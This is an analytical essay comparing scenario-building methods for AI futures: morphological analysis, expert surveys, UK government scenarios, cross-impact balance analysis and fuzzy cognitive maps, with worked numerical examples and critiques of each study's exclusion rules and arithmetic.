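The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has published enough of its method for outsiders to check the arithmetic. Its team worked on the scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 and began with 25 factors, which it calls parameters. It chose each one for "decision relevance", meaning that a change in the parameter could alter a major decision, such as where to put billions in AI investment or what an international agreement should contain.

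The team then cut the list to nine parameters by testing for "causal independence". It removed parameters that were too far upstream, which matter mainly through their effect on other parameters, and those too far downstream, which other parameters largely determine. It removed public backlash as too far upstream because the team thought it would matter by making an agreement more likely and by stopping developers from building larger models. It removed job losses as too far downstream because they depend on how much AI systems can do by themselves. The published lists contain only 22 of the 25 parameters.

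Each of the nine became a yes-or-no question.

| Parameter | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI agents reliably carry out well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average paying jobs |
| Automated research | AI agents can make AI research and development at least three times faster |
| Guardrails | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
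| Scalable alignment | A known method makes AI systems share their developer's goals even when humans can no longer judge their work |
| Narrow American lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
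| Escalating rivalry | The American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to win the AI race |
| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding framework that restricts advanced AI |

Some thresholds are precise. Misuse, for example, counts as large-scale if it kills more than a million people, causes over 100 billion in damage or shifts an election result by more than 3 percent. Precise thresholds help a team agree on what an outcome means, but they create some odd boundaries, such as putting a developer that is 11 months ahead in a different scenario from one that is 13 months ahead.

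Nine such questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The centre discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, looking at two or three parameters at a time, and published four exclusions:

- Unsolved alignment without automated research, because AI systems would be less capable and alignment therefore less critical.
- A clear front-runner together with a narrow American lead and no safety agreement.
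- Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse.
- Escalating rivalry without automated research, because AI would probably not become a national security priority.

### How far the exclusions go

Two of the four rules cover automated research, alignment and rivalry, and they leave five of the eight combinations of those factors. If AI systems can automate research, alignment may or may not be solved and rivalry may or may not escalate, which gives four combinations. If they can't, the only combination left is solved alignment without escalating rivalry. Another rule leaves three of the four combinations of open-weight models and guardrails, and the remaining rule leaves seven of the eight combinations of the front-runner, the American lead and the agreement. No rule involves useful agents, so both outcomes remain possible.

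These groups share no parameter, so 5 × 3 × 7 × 2 = 210 combinations remain after the exclusions, about 41 percent of the original 512. The centre ended up with ten narratives.

It may have applied other exclusions that it didn't publish, and a few more seem obvious. AI agents that triple the speed of AI research but can't manage routine office tasks are hard to imagine, and excluding that pair of outcomes would reduce the number of combinations to 126. Two governments would also have trouble racing for supremacy while honouring a binding agreement to restrain development. Excluding that pair too would leave 102 combinations, still about ten times as many as most readers would want.

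Most of the remaining work was therefore grouping combinations by judgement. The team named the futures that policymakers most needed to see, described each by a few decisive states, and asked whether a change in the other states would alter the story much. Its published example is competition between the United States and China, where the decisive states are automated research, a narrow American lead and no agreement. Of the 210 combinations, 24 contain all three. The team merged variations in alignment or open-weight models into other scenarios if they didn't change what the scenario meant for decisions.

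Another team could easily group these 24 differently. If nobody knows how to align the systems, the government that wins the race may not control its own systems, and another team might treat that as a separate future. The centre says in one place that it didn't aim for a fixed number of scenarios, and in another that it wanted no more than ten. The limit was sensible, but it reflects how many scenarios readers can manage and is very little evidence of how many distinct futures there are.

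### Problems in the rules

Two of the four exclusions are based on relevance. The centre considers it plausible that open-weight models could rival closed ones, and says it left out the harmless case "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. This is a legitimate choice for a team that wants to warn people about misuse. But it could mislead a government that uses the scenarios to decide whether to restrict open-weight models, because the rule allows such models only in scenarios where they do great harm.

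The centre's notation for this rule is also reversed. It excludes open-weight models with inadequate guardrails, the misuse case that the centre meant to keep. The count is 210 either way.

If we apply the exclusion of unsolved alignment as written, alignment is solved in every remaining future without automated research, although we wouldn't expect slow progress in AI to guarantee that. The centre's reasoning supports the milder step of ignoring alignment in those futures, which would merge each pair of combinations that differ only in alignment and also leave 210.

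The rule about a front-runner depends on a definition that the centre gives in two incompatible ways. In its list of parameters, the American lead is narrow if it is less than a year, but in explaining the exclusion, the centre defines the same parameter as a lead of at least a year. The rule makes sense only with the definition in the list. An American company that is a year ahead of all its competitors is also a year ahead of the Chinese ones, so the American lead can't be narrow. Under the other definition, the two states are compatible, so the explanation probably contains a mistake.

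Even with the definition from the list, the rule may exclude more than the centre intended. If a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone, the best American developer would still count as "less than a year ahead" of it. Read literally, the rule would therefore exclude every future in which a Chinese company has a clear lead and there is no agreement. A third answer for that parameter, "China leads", would have avoided this.

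The rule that excludes rivalry without automated research has a different weakness, which is that governments may race towards automated research before anyone has it. In the centre's own Arms Race scenario, a state-backed training run comes first and brings a leap in automation. A combination describes a single moment, so two outcomes that are incompatible in 2030 may still occur one after the other.

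### From ten narratives to five scenarios

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five final scenarios with two endings each. In The Plateau, for example, progress slows because developers run out of good training data. One ending, A Bright Winter, has cheap, widely available AI and no catastrophe. In the other, Decentralised Mayhem, a research collective breaks the safeguards of a downloadable model, uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them for a wave of cyberattacks. The final set is more balanced than the exclusion rule, because A Bright Winter comes close to the outcome the rule had excluded, in which open models are harmless.

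The centre made several changes that were not based on the table. Twenty experts from academia, civil society and government commented on drafts. The centre had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but after hearing arguments for a long standoff, it wrote an ending for each. Because of the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, it also added an ending to the Take-off scenario in which more countries and companies develop advanced AI. The centre acknowledges that the scenarios evolved beyond the ten narratives.

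At the end, Özcan and colleagues place the five scenarios on a chart to help readers compare them. Its two axes are how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is, and they warn that neither is precisely defined. This seems a better use of two axes than generating the scenarios from them, because the other parameters have already shaped the scenarios by then.

The centre also attached numbers to the scenarios. For instance, the computing power of the largest training run initially grows 2.5 times a year in The Plateau and 3.5 times a year in Take-off. The centre chose these rates to match the storylines, so they make the scenarios easier to compare but aren't evidence for them.

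### What independent factors leave out

The test of causal independence is useful because, when one factor largely determines another, many combinations of the two are impossible and would clutter the table. But the test also removes the factors through which one development leads to another, and a story needs those.

Public backlash is the clearest case. The centre dropped it because it makes an agreement more likely, but that is a reason to keep it if the question is how an agreement could come about. Decentralised Mayhem still includes anger at the AI industry, with protests in major capitals, and governments hastily ban the open publication of large models. The writers had to use their own knowledge to restore a link that the selection had removed.

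The remaining nine aren't independent either. In its reasons for including them, the centre describes many ways they influence each other. For example, it thinks that misuse affects the chances of an arms race or a treaty, that an arms race tempts developers to cut corners on safety, and that a large lead gives a developer more time to work on alignment. Morphological analysis can use such beliefs only as reasons to rule out a pair of outcomes. The analyst can't record an influence that makes a combination less likely but still possible.

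Cross-impact balance keeps the influences between factors and adds up their scores. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) applied it to 11 factors with 45 states in total, which have 4.05 million combinations, and found that very few were stable.

### Letting a survey do the choosing

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) had already applied morphological analysis to AI in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, with far more factors and much less discussion. Working at the National Intelligence University in the United States, they defined 14 factors, each with three or four states, in three groups covering the technology itself, the AI race and its risks, and measures of control. They count 15,116,544 combinations and 47 states, though the states they list add up to 46.

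The survey went to AI researchers (including some at OpenAI and DeepMind), risk analysts in defence and intelligence, and members of online forums about AI safety. Respondents rated how likely each state was and how much it would affect society and security. There were 79 sets of answers on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many people found harder to judge. Beginners' ratings varied widely, while those of more experienced respondents stayed closer to the average.

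The respondents rated a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence within days or less, highest for impact (88 out of 100). An arms race scored 86, and AI systems that seek influence scored 84. But the respondents rated the likelihood of a fast takeoff at only 45, and that of development confined to a single laboratory or government programme at 38. They thought it more likely (66) that leading companies in several countries would reach advanced AI together. Kilian and colleagues take this as a sign that experts were moving away from the older view that one laboratory would make a sudden breakthrough.

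These scores aren't probabilities in the usual sense. Respondents gave 42 to advanced AI arriving in under 20 years, 66 to it arriving in 20 to 40 years, and 43 to it arriving later. Only one of these should be true, so probabilities would add up to no more than 100, but the scores add up to 151. The researchers had told respondents to rate each state separately, partly because some participants objected that the states overlapped.

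In an ordinary morphological analysis, experts would next judge which states fit together. Kilian and colleagues instead averaged the likelihood ratings of the two states in each pair. An arms race was rated 67 and weak international governance 44, so that pair gets 55.5. Strong international governance was rated 43, so an arms race with strong governance gets 55. Weak governance clearly fits an arms race much better, but the averages hardly differ because respondents did not rate combinations of states.

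The paper describes a step for removing inconsistent pairs of states, but that step can't have removed many. The paper's 46 states form only 981 pairs if each pair takes its states from different factors, or 1,119 if we include three more states, about the origins of superintelligence, defined in an appendix. The paper reports that 1,120 pairs remained after the check, which is more than either total.

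They then used k-means clustering, in which a computer sorts items into a chosen number of groups so that those with similar values end up together. They settled on four groups and wrote a future for each:

- *Balancing Act*, where countries turn inward and progress takes more than 40 years.
- *Accelerating Change*, where technology giants dominate and institutions can't keep up.
- *Shadow Intelligent Networks*, where capability emerges from many connected systems.
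- *Emergence*, where a secretive programme outside the West achieves a fast takeoff during an arms race.

The algorithm groups states with similar scores, but two developments can be equally likely and equally harmful yet unrelated. This probably explains some strange combinations. In *Accelerating Change*, safety standards and governance are in good shape "despite the geopolitical environment", as the researchers note, so a writer would have to invent a reason.

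Another part of the study comes closer to showing which outcomes belong together. The researchers linked states whose ratings were correlated, and a network program found two groups. One included an arms race, weak governance, fast takeoff and arrival in under 20 years, and the other included cooperation, strong governance and arrival after 40 years. Each group looks like the outline of a scenario. Correlated ratings don't show that one development causes another, but they seem a better starting point than the averages used to produce the four futures.

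### The British scenarios of 2026

The Government Office for Science combined morphological analysis with workshops for its original scenarios in 2023, and more than 70 experts took part. As the first section described, the office cut 32 combinations to 13 by elimination, then to five by a vote. This at least separates the choices made by analysis from those made by preference.

For the 2026 set, the office says that it used the same methodology, but it doesn't describe another round of elimination or voting. It reviewed the old factors, rewrote the evidence for them, and separated the displacement of workers from adoption, which made six factors instead of five. It also placed each factor on a scale from 1 to 5. Six factors with five steps each have 15,625 combinations, and the office chose these five:

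| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what the office thinks possible by 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means systems substantially more capable than today's.

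Judging by its list of changes, the office seems to have started from the old stories and adjusted the scores to suit them. Slow Burn replaces a scenario called "AI Disappoints", and the office lowered its adoption score from 2 to 1 so that it would show the lowest plausible adoption. It raised adoption in Transformation Economy from 3 to 5, because AI can't replace large numbers of workers unless firms adopt it. It merged two older scenarios about dangerous AI into Take-Off and cut that scenario's safety score from 4 to 1. It also added a new scenario, Augmented Growth, partly to balance risks with opportunities. Slow Burn's access score is 2 in the list but 3 in the scenario itself.

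This is a reasonable way to update a set that departments already use, but it isn't elimination, and it doesn't show which combinations the office considered and rejected. Readers can check some combinations against an annex that sets out how the office thinks each factor affects the others. According to the annex, low global cooperation will probably reduce security, but Transformation Economy has the lowest score for cooperation and a 4 for security. The narrative attributes the good security to technical research. That may be enough when two American companies develop the leading systems, but the combination goes against the office's own map.

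The table also shows that only one scenario has the highest capability, and that scenario has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. A department therefore can't use the set to test a policy for a world where AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and remains under control. That world would still raise hard questions about jobs and who owns the systems.

Users select from the set again according to what matters to them. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed high capability because it wanted to know how the health system would deploy and govern advanced AI. It dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows, kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended those three further into the future.

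## Testing combinations with cross-impact balances

Cross-impact balance (CIB) lets an analyst record that one state makes another harder to reach without ruling it out, and that a third state could offset this. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, developed the method in 2001 and described it in detail in a 2006 article. The analyst scores how strongly each state of each factor promotes or hinders each state of the others, and a computer uses the scores to test every combination of states.

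### Why the method does without probabilities

Gordon and Hayward introduced cross-impact analysis in 1968, and its classic form works with probabilities. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) describes the procedure. Experts estimate how likely each event is by itself, then how likely it would be if each of the other events occurred in turn. A computer checks whether the estimates are consistent, usually by running many random simulations, and generates likely combinations. Five events need 25 estimates, five for the events by themselves and 20 for one event given another.

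The estimates have to obey the laws of probability, and people's guesses often don't. Suppose an expert thinks a serious AI incident has a 30 percent chance, a safety agreement has a 50 percent chance, and an incident under an agreement has a 20 percent chance. Her estimates imply a 40 percent chance of an incident without an agreement, whether or not she believes it. With 20 events there are hundreds of such implied probabilities. Weimer-Jehle (2009) reports in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* that some critics objected to basing complex calculations on expert judgement at all.

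In a CIB study, the experts answer an easier question, which is how strongly one state promotes or hinders another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. The analyst also learns less, because the method identifies which combinations are consistent if the experts' judgements are right, but not how likely any of them is.

### Adding up the scores

For each pair of factors, the analyst fills in a small block of scores, with a row for each state of the influencing factor and a column for each state of the influenced one. In the five-factor example, public opposition (O) promotes a binding safety agreement (T) with a strength of +3, which gives this block:

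| | T absent | T in force |
|---|---|---|
| O low | +3 | −3 |
| O high | −3 | +3 |

Each row adds up to zero. The method works without this, but Weimer-Jehle recommends it because anything that promotes one state of a factor holds back its other states.

To test a combination, the analyst takes the row for the state that each factor is in and adds up these rows. The sum that a state receives is its impact score:

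θⱼ(l) = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

Here zᵢ is the state of factor i in the combination, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score that this state gives to state l of factor j. The sum runs over all factors except j. The combination is consistent if, for every factor j and every state l of that factor,

θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(l)

In other words, no factor has an alternative state that the rest of the combination supports more strongly. A tie counts as a pass.

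Weimer-Jehle illustrates the method with five people who each agree with a statement, disagree with it or don't care, and who are influenced by some of the others. Two of the 243 possible combinations of opinion are consistent. In one, nobody cares, and in the other, Nancy and Max agree and the other three disagree. Tom and Ray share an opinion in both although neither influences the other directly, so the calculation accounts for indirect influence without multiplying anything.

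Weimer-Jehle proves that an analyst can multiply all the scores one factor receives by the same positive number without changing which combinations are consistent. This matters for the complaint that MICMAC rankings depend on "strong" being three times "weak", because the analyst has to compare only influences on the same factor. She must decide whether public opposition affects the agreement more than rivalry does, but a 3 in the agreement column needn't mean the same as a 3 in the incidents column.

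### The five-factor example

Every factor in the example has two states. A factor counts as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, where "present" means high for automated research (R), rivalry (V) and opposition (O), in force for the agreement (T), and "has happened" for the incident (I). Each arrow adds its strength, multiplied by the sign of the factor it starts from, to the score for the present state of the factor it points to, and subtracts the same amount from the score for the absent state. A factor therefore belongs in its present state if that state's score is positive, and in its absent state if the score is negative.

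The table shows the score of each factor's "present" state in two of the 32 combinations. In "Race without agreement", every factor except T is present.

| Factor | Sum for the present state | All five present | Race without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 3V − 2T | 3 − 2 = +1 | 3 + 2 = +5 |
| V | 2R | +2 | +2 |
| T | 3O − 2V | 3 − 2 = +1 | 3 − 2 = +1 |
| I | 2R − T | 2 − 1 = +1 | 2 + 1 = +3 |
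| O | 3I | +3 | +3 |

When all five factors are present, every score is positive, so the combination is consistent. When all five are absent, every score changes sign, so that combination is consistent too. The combination with a race but no agreement is inconsistent only because the agreement is absent while its present state scores +1 and its absent state scores −1.

The other 29 combinations also fail, and the reason can be worked out by hand. Research is the only factor that influences rivalry, so the two must match. The incident is the only factor that influences opposition, so those two must match as well. Rivalry affects research more strongly than the agreement does, and research affects incidents more strongly than the agreement does, so all four factors must be present or absent together. Opposition then pushes the agreement to match them with 3 points, and rivalry pushes it the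 other way with 2, so the agreement must match them too.

In the first consistent future, states race to automate research, a serious incident has happened, the public is alarmed, and governments have signed an agreement that hasn't ended the race. In the other, research is slow, rivalry is low, there has been no serious incident, and governments have seen no need for a treaty. An analyst working by elimination might well have ruled out high rivalry together with a binding agreement, because the two work against each other, and so lost the first future. CIB keeps it because public opposition outweighs the effect of rivalry.

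The quiet future is somewhat suspect, though, because Weimer-Jehle proves that when scores are symmetrical in this way, the opposite of every consistent combination is also consistent. The symmetry is also a strong assumption, since it implies that the absence of an incident calms the public as much as an incident alarms it, which is hard to believe. If an absent factor instead has no effect on anything, four combinations are consistent: everything present, everything absent, the agreement alone, and the agreement with public opposition. Only the first is consistent without relying on a tie. CIB allows different scores for the two rows of a block, and analysts should probably use that freedom more often, even though simply reversing the signs is convenient.

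### Two points and a treaty

Suppose another analyst thinks that rivalry is a slightly bigger obstacle to an agreement and that public opposition is slightly less effective. She changes V→T from −2 to −3 and O→T from +3 to +2. When rivalry and opposition are both high, the agreement's present state now scores 2 − 3 = −1. The two consistent combinations are now the one with everything present except the agreement and the one with only the agreement present. The race without a treaty therefore passes the test it failed before, while the race with a treaty now fails.

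Each change is one point on a coarse scale, and neither analyst could say much in defence of a 2 over a 3. Other changes have quite different effects:

| Change to the map | Consistent combinations |
|---|---|
| None | All present; all absent |
| V→T from −2 to −3 | All present; all absent; all except T; only T |
| O→T from +3 to +2 | All present; all absent; all except T; only T |
| Both of these changes | All except T; only T |
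| V→R from +3 to +2 and T→R from −2 to −3 | None |
| R→I from +2 to +1 and T→I from −1 to −2 | None |
| V→T from −2 to +2 | All present; all absent |
| Every strength set to 1, signs kept | All present; all absent; all except T; only T |

A sensitivity run tests such changes systematically. Making one of the eight arrows one point stronger or weaker gives 16 altered maps. The same two combinations pass in 14 of them, and in the other two the agreement's states tie, so it can be present or absent. Changing two arrows at once gives 112 maps. The original pair still passes in 109 of them, the treaty's state is reversed in one, and two have no consistent combination.

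In both of the last two maps, the dampening loops dominate. In one, the agreement restrains research more than rivalry drives it, so research slows, incidents and public opposition decline, and the agreement loses the support it needs to hold research back. In the other, the agreement prevents incidents so well that the public stops caring about having one. Weimer-Jehle shows that a map without a consistent combination always has at least one cycle, a series of combinations that repeats forever. An analyst who looked only at the list of consistent combinations would find it empty and might think she had made a mistake, when the map describes an agreement that comes and goes.

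The row with V→T at +2 shows the scores of the colleague who thinks rivalry makes treaties more likely. She and the first analyst disagree about the direction of an influence, but their maps have the same consistent combinations. The analyst who moved two scores by only one point gets different ones. A team that runs these tests before its meeting can spend the time on the scores that affect the outcome.

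### A model of the whole world

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, has used CIB on a much larger scale. It built the Polycrisis Core Model to study where the world's economic, political and environmental crises could lead by 2040. Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) report the results of the August 2025 version in *Polycrisis Core Model*. That version has 11 factors, including the economy, world order, conflict, food and climate. To test the 4.05 million combinations, the team entered more than 1,800 scores and used the software ScenarioWizard to add them up.

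Eleven combinations were consistent. The team groups nine of them as "Illiberal Decline", marked by poverty, authoritarian politics and violence. Of the other two, "Mad Max" is a general collapse, and "Hope" combines strong democracy, low inequality and breakthroughs in clean energy.

The nine consistent combinations are four futures with variations, so the team was right to group them. The combinations in each of two pairs differ only in whether warming by 2100 exceeds 4 degrees. Those in a third pair differ only in the type of government, and the remaining three differ only in the kind of conflict. If two consistent combinations differ in only one factor, the two states of that factor must have tied. Ties are the easiest results to upset, since a one-point change can break them. Mad Max has a margin of one point over the nearest alternative, and Hope has two.

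Homer-Dixon and colleagues also estimate how many combinations lead to each future. The software takes an inconsistent combination, moves its factors towards the states with the highest scores, and repeats this until nothing changes. More than three million combinations end in Illiberal Decline, about 540,000 in Mad Max and about 11,000 in Hope. The 11 futures together account for 3.59 million combinations, and the other 460,000 or so presumably end in cycles.

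The team calls the consistent scenarios the world's most probable futures, but that doesn't follow from the analysis. The count weights every starting combination equally, and most of the four million look nothing like the present world. A scenario that few of them lead to could still be the most likely one from where we are now. The institute's director presented a third version of the model in April 2026 (Homer-Dixon, 2026, *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0*). *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (Homer-Dixon, August 2026) describes the model's results as the world's "most plausible states", which is easier to defend.

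The team's way of scoring uncertainty is also open to question. In this model, a bigger number means that the team is more confident about an influence, not that the influence is stronger. A weak influence that experts are sure of could therefore outweigh a strong one that they doubt. A zero can mean that a state has little or no influence, that its opposing effects cancel out, or that the team was too uncertain to judge. The calculation therefore treats a link the team couldn't judge as though it didn't exist.

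Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect their errors to be mostly unbiased and to cancel out. That may be true of small scoring errors, but it's less convincing for the unknown links, because the team sets them all to the same value. The team is testing the model for bias and plans to publish the scores with a justification for each, so that other people can enter their own scores.

AI is not a factor in the 2025 version. The closest factor is information technology, whose rollout can be limited, managed or unmanaged. A managed rollout appears in Hope, but it also appears in two futures with an international war, so this factor doesn't separate the good outcomes from the bad ones. To study AI with the model, someone would have to add it as a factor and score its links with the other 11.

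### Cross-impact studies of AI

Published CIB studies of AI futures are hard to find. *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, from the developers' institute, ZIRIUS, lists energy, climate and sustainability as the typical fields of use. Koessler and Schuett encourage companies trying to build AGI to use the probabilistic form of cross-impact analysis before important decisions such as releasing a model. A company could list events like a rival's release, a funding round or the founding of a new competitor, then examine how its own release would change the chances of each. Koessler and Schuett warn that collecting and analysing opinions can take months, and they found no empirical studies of how accurate the results are.

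Koessler and Schuett cite the survey by Kilian and colleagues as a cross-impact study of AI, but that label is misleading because nobody in the survey judged how one state would affect another. Their other example, a 2016 study of humanoid robots, does link advances in one component technology to advances in the others, but it doesn't cover the technology's effects on society.

Filling the gap wouldn't be very hard. The Centre for Future Generations' nine yes-or-no parameters form 72 directed pairs, each with a block of four scores. That makes 288 scores, and if each row adds up to zero, half of them follow from the other half. The centre has already described many of the influences in words. With scores attached, readers could see whether it left out a Chinese front-runner or a harmless open-weight model because of its beliefs about the world or because the team wasn't interested.

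### Futures that don't settle

A combination passes the test only if it would persist undisturbed, but many situations that planners worry about are temporary. For example, governments might race for six years without an agreement before an incident forces them to sign one. A race without an agreement is inconsistent in the original five-factor map, so a list of consistent combinations leaves out those six years, even though a government may need a plan most during that time.

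The simplest remedy is to tolerate small failures. Weimer-Jehle measures how far each factor's state scores above or below its best alternative, and the worst of these values is the consistency of the combination. In the race without an agreement, the absence of an agreement scores −1 and its presence scores +1, a shortfall of 2 points. An analyst who tolerates a shortfall of 2 points accepts four of the 32 combinations: the original pair, the race without an agreement, and the agreement alone. Tolerating 4 points adds no others. The tolerance works well in this example because it brings back the future that people discuss most and only one other. But the method has no rule for how large the tolerance should be, and 6 points would let in 16 combinations.

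Ross and Ross (2026) write in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* that their CIB method remains tied to equilibria and would need fundamental changes to model a real break in the system. They applied it to Germany's energy transition, with a language model playing the experts who gave the scores. In *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, Ross (2026) used the same data to measure how unsettled a series of combinations is along the way. On average, 43 percent of the periods in one set of runs were inconsistent. That figure depends heavily on the limit Ross set on the number of corrections the computer could make in each period, so it is weak evidence of how unsettled German energy policy will be.

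CIB can also represent conditions, even though it adds up influences. Weimer-Jehle shows how to express a rule such as governments signing an agreement only if public opposition is high and rivalry is low. Suppose high opposition gives an agreement +1 and low opposition −2, while low rivalry gives it +1 and high rivalry −2. The agreement then scores +2 if both conditions are met, but scores −1 and fails if only one is. Weimer-Jehle proves that CIB can represent any system with a finite number of states in this way, although the analyst may have to add auxiliary factors. In practice, though, experts who fill in a block for one pair of factors at a time are unlikely to think of a condition that involves three.

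### Surprises and probabilities

Salo, Bunn and colleagues (2022), in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, object to assessing risks with versions of the method that leave out probabilities. A risk assessor wants an estimate that may be too high but is not too low, and a list of consistent combinations doesn't guarantee that. Ross also cites their criticism that a consistency test can leave very few scenarios or none, as happened with two of the altered five-factor maps. The test removes futures such as a catastrophe that needs several developments to go against the general trend.

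They propose going back to probabilities, with a method that accepts several kinds of statement about how likely outcomes are and how they depend on one another. This is the right choice for someone who has to quantify a risk. But it brings back the demands on experts that CIB was meant to avoid, and the analyst may still miss extreme scenarios. Koessler and Schuett point out that the random simulations in probabilistic cross-impact analysis concentrate on the most likely scenarios and may neglect catastrophes.

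Ross tries a compromise that keeps the scores but treats them as uncertain. The experts also say how confident they are in each score. In each of 500 runs, the computer replaces every score with a random draw from a bell curve around the original, which is wider when confidence is low. Germany ended up with high emissions in 14 of the runs (2.8 percent). The frequency of that outcome stayed at or near zero when Ross didn't vary the scores in this way.

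Ross warns against reading the 2.8 percent as the probability of high emissions. The figure also calls for caution because the spread of each bell curve doubles in the second period, triples in the third, and keeps growing. In the data from Ross and Ross, the least certain scores start with a standard deviation of 1.5 on a scale from −3 to +3. By the third period, those scores retain little of the experts' original judgement, so some of the surprises are probably noise. Looking at which scores had changed in the 14 runs would be more informative, because an energy expert could then say whether such changes are believable.

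Varying the scores also can't add anything to the map. Ross says the method examines unknowns only within the existing factors and their influences, and leaves missing factors to future work. Even if the military strategist who left public opposition off his map ran it ten thousand times with random scores, he would never see the public force governments into a treaty.

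## Running the map through time

A list of consistent combinations gives the stable states a map can reach, but a scenario also needs the sequence of changes over time. To find one, the analyst picks a starting situation and repeatedly calculates what each factor does next, until nothing changes or the end date arrives. She can use a fuzzy cognitive map, system dynamics or probabilities, each of which requires different information.

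### Fuzzy cognitive maps

Researchers first proposed fuzzy cognitive maps, the computable version of Axelrod's diagrams, in the 1980s. Each factor has a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and each arrow has a weight from −1 to 1. *Automatic Generation of Individual Fuzzy Cognitive Maps from Longitudinal Data* (2022) gives an example in which a stress value of 1 means as much stress as is physically possible, and a weight of 0.5 on the arrow from stress to depression means that stress moderately increases depression. Gruetzemacher and Paradice think the maps' most useful feature may be that they combine experts' opinions with economic and technical indicators.

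At each step, the computer takes a factor's current value, adds the weighted values of the factors that influence it, and squeezes the total back into the range from 0 to 1:

Aⱼ(t+1) = f( Aⱼ(t) + Σᵢ wᵢⱼ Aᵢ(t) )

Here Aⱼ(t) is the value of factor j at step t, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the arrow from i to j, and f is the squeezing function. Some versions of the formula leave out the factor's own current value. The computer updates all the factors at once and stops when the factors of interest barely change from one step to the next, or when it reaches a maximum number of steps.

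The run can end in a fixed point, where nothing changes any more; a limit cycle, where the same few situations repeat in the same order; or chaos, where the situations never repeat. *Converting Sequenced Fuzzy Cognitive Maps to Causal Virtual Worlds* (2026) gives a simple example of a limit cycle, using a map of dolphins and a shark with only five factors. The cycle has four steps, which form a short story. A threat makes the dolphins cluster and flee, fleeing tires them, the tired dolphins rest, and the shark catches up while they are resting, so the threat returns.

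*The Agentic Leash* (2026) turns a Wall Street Journal article on AI by Henry Kissinger and colleagues into a map of 15 factors, and treats the cycles of such maps as "scenario-like answers" to what-if questions. People who write about feedback in prose often have to guess the outcome, and their readers can't easily check the guess. That is a good reason to run a map, but the run tests only whether the conclusion follows from the article's causal claims, which may themselves be wrong.

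Analysts usually want a fixed point because it is easier to draw conclusions from. *Short-term Cognitive Networks, Flexible Reasoning and Nonsynaptic Learning* (2018) notes that a fixed point is less desirable for forecasting a time series, because a model that has settled can't reproduce fluctuations. Fixed points can also be a problem for scenario writers. *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2023) points out that a map with only one fixed point ends there whatever the starting values.

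The five-factor example has this defect if the analyst runs it in the most ordinary way, dividing its scores by 3 so that they lie between −1 and 1 and using the S-shaped function f(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The slope of this curve is never more than a quarter, and the weights acting on any factor, including its own, add up to at most 2.67 in absolute value. The largest gap between two runs therefore shrinks by at least a third at every step, and all runs end in the same place. Every factor finishes between 0.72 and 0.83, even if all five start at zero. The quiet future, which passed the consistency test, no longer appears, and the starting level of rivalry makes no difference to the outcome. An analyst who ran the map once might report that an agreement is "74 percent in force" without noticing that any start would have given the same number.

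### One map, different stories

A cruder rule keeps the two futures separate. As in the consistency test, each factor is either present (+1) or absent (−1). The computer adds up the scores a factor receives and makes it present if the sum is positive and absent if the sum is negative. Suppose the story begins with only state rivalry (V) present. Governments are already competing, but research isn't automated, there is no agreement, no serious incident has happened and the public is calm.

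If the computer updates all five factors at once, this happens:

| Step | Factors present |
|---|---|
| Start | V |
| 1 | R |
| 2 | V, I |
| 3 | R, O |
| 4 | V, T, I |
| 5 | R, O (the same as step 3) |

From step 3 onwards, the map alternates between two situations, and all five factors flip each time. This is absurd as a story, because automated research (R) exists only when rivalry doesn't, and the agreement (T) appears at one step and vanishes at the next.

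With these scores, as in the consistency test, research always copies rivalry and rivalry always copies research. When both copy at the same time, they swap values at every step. Of the 32 possible starting combinations, the 16 in which research and rivalry differ therefore end in this cycle. Eight of the others end with all five factors present and eight with all five absent.

Now suppose the computer updates one factor at a time, so that each one responds to the latest values of the others. In the order R, I, O, T:

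1. Research scores 3 + 2 = +5 and becomes automated.
2. The incident (I) scores 2 + 1 = +3 and happens.
3. Public opposition (O) scores +3 and becomes high.
4. The agreement scores 3 − 2 = +1 and comes into force.

Rivalry then scores +2 and stays high, so all five factors are present and nothing changes after that. The sequence makes a usable plot in which competition pushes laboratories to automate, an accident follows, the public is outraged, and governments sign a treaty while still competing.

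If the computer updates rivalry first, rivalry scores 2 × −1 = −2 and disappears. Every other factor is already absent and stays that way. In this story, the governments find that neither side has a research lead worth fearing and lose interest in the contest.

The same map, scores and starting point have produced a treaty after a disaster, a quiet world and endless switching back and forth, depending only on the order of calculation. If the computer picks factors at random, the ending is a coin toss, decided only by whether it picks research or rivalry first.

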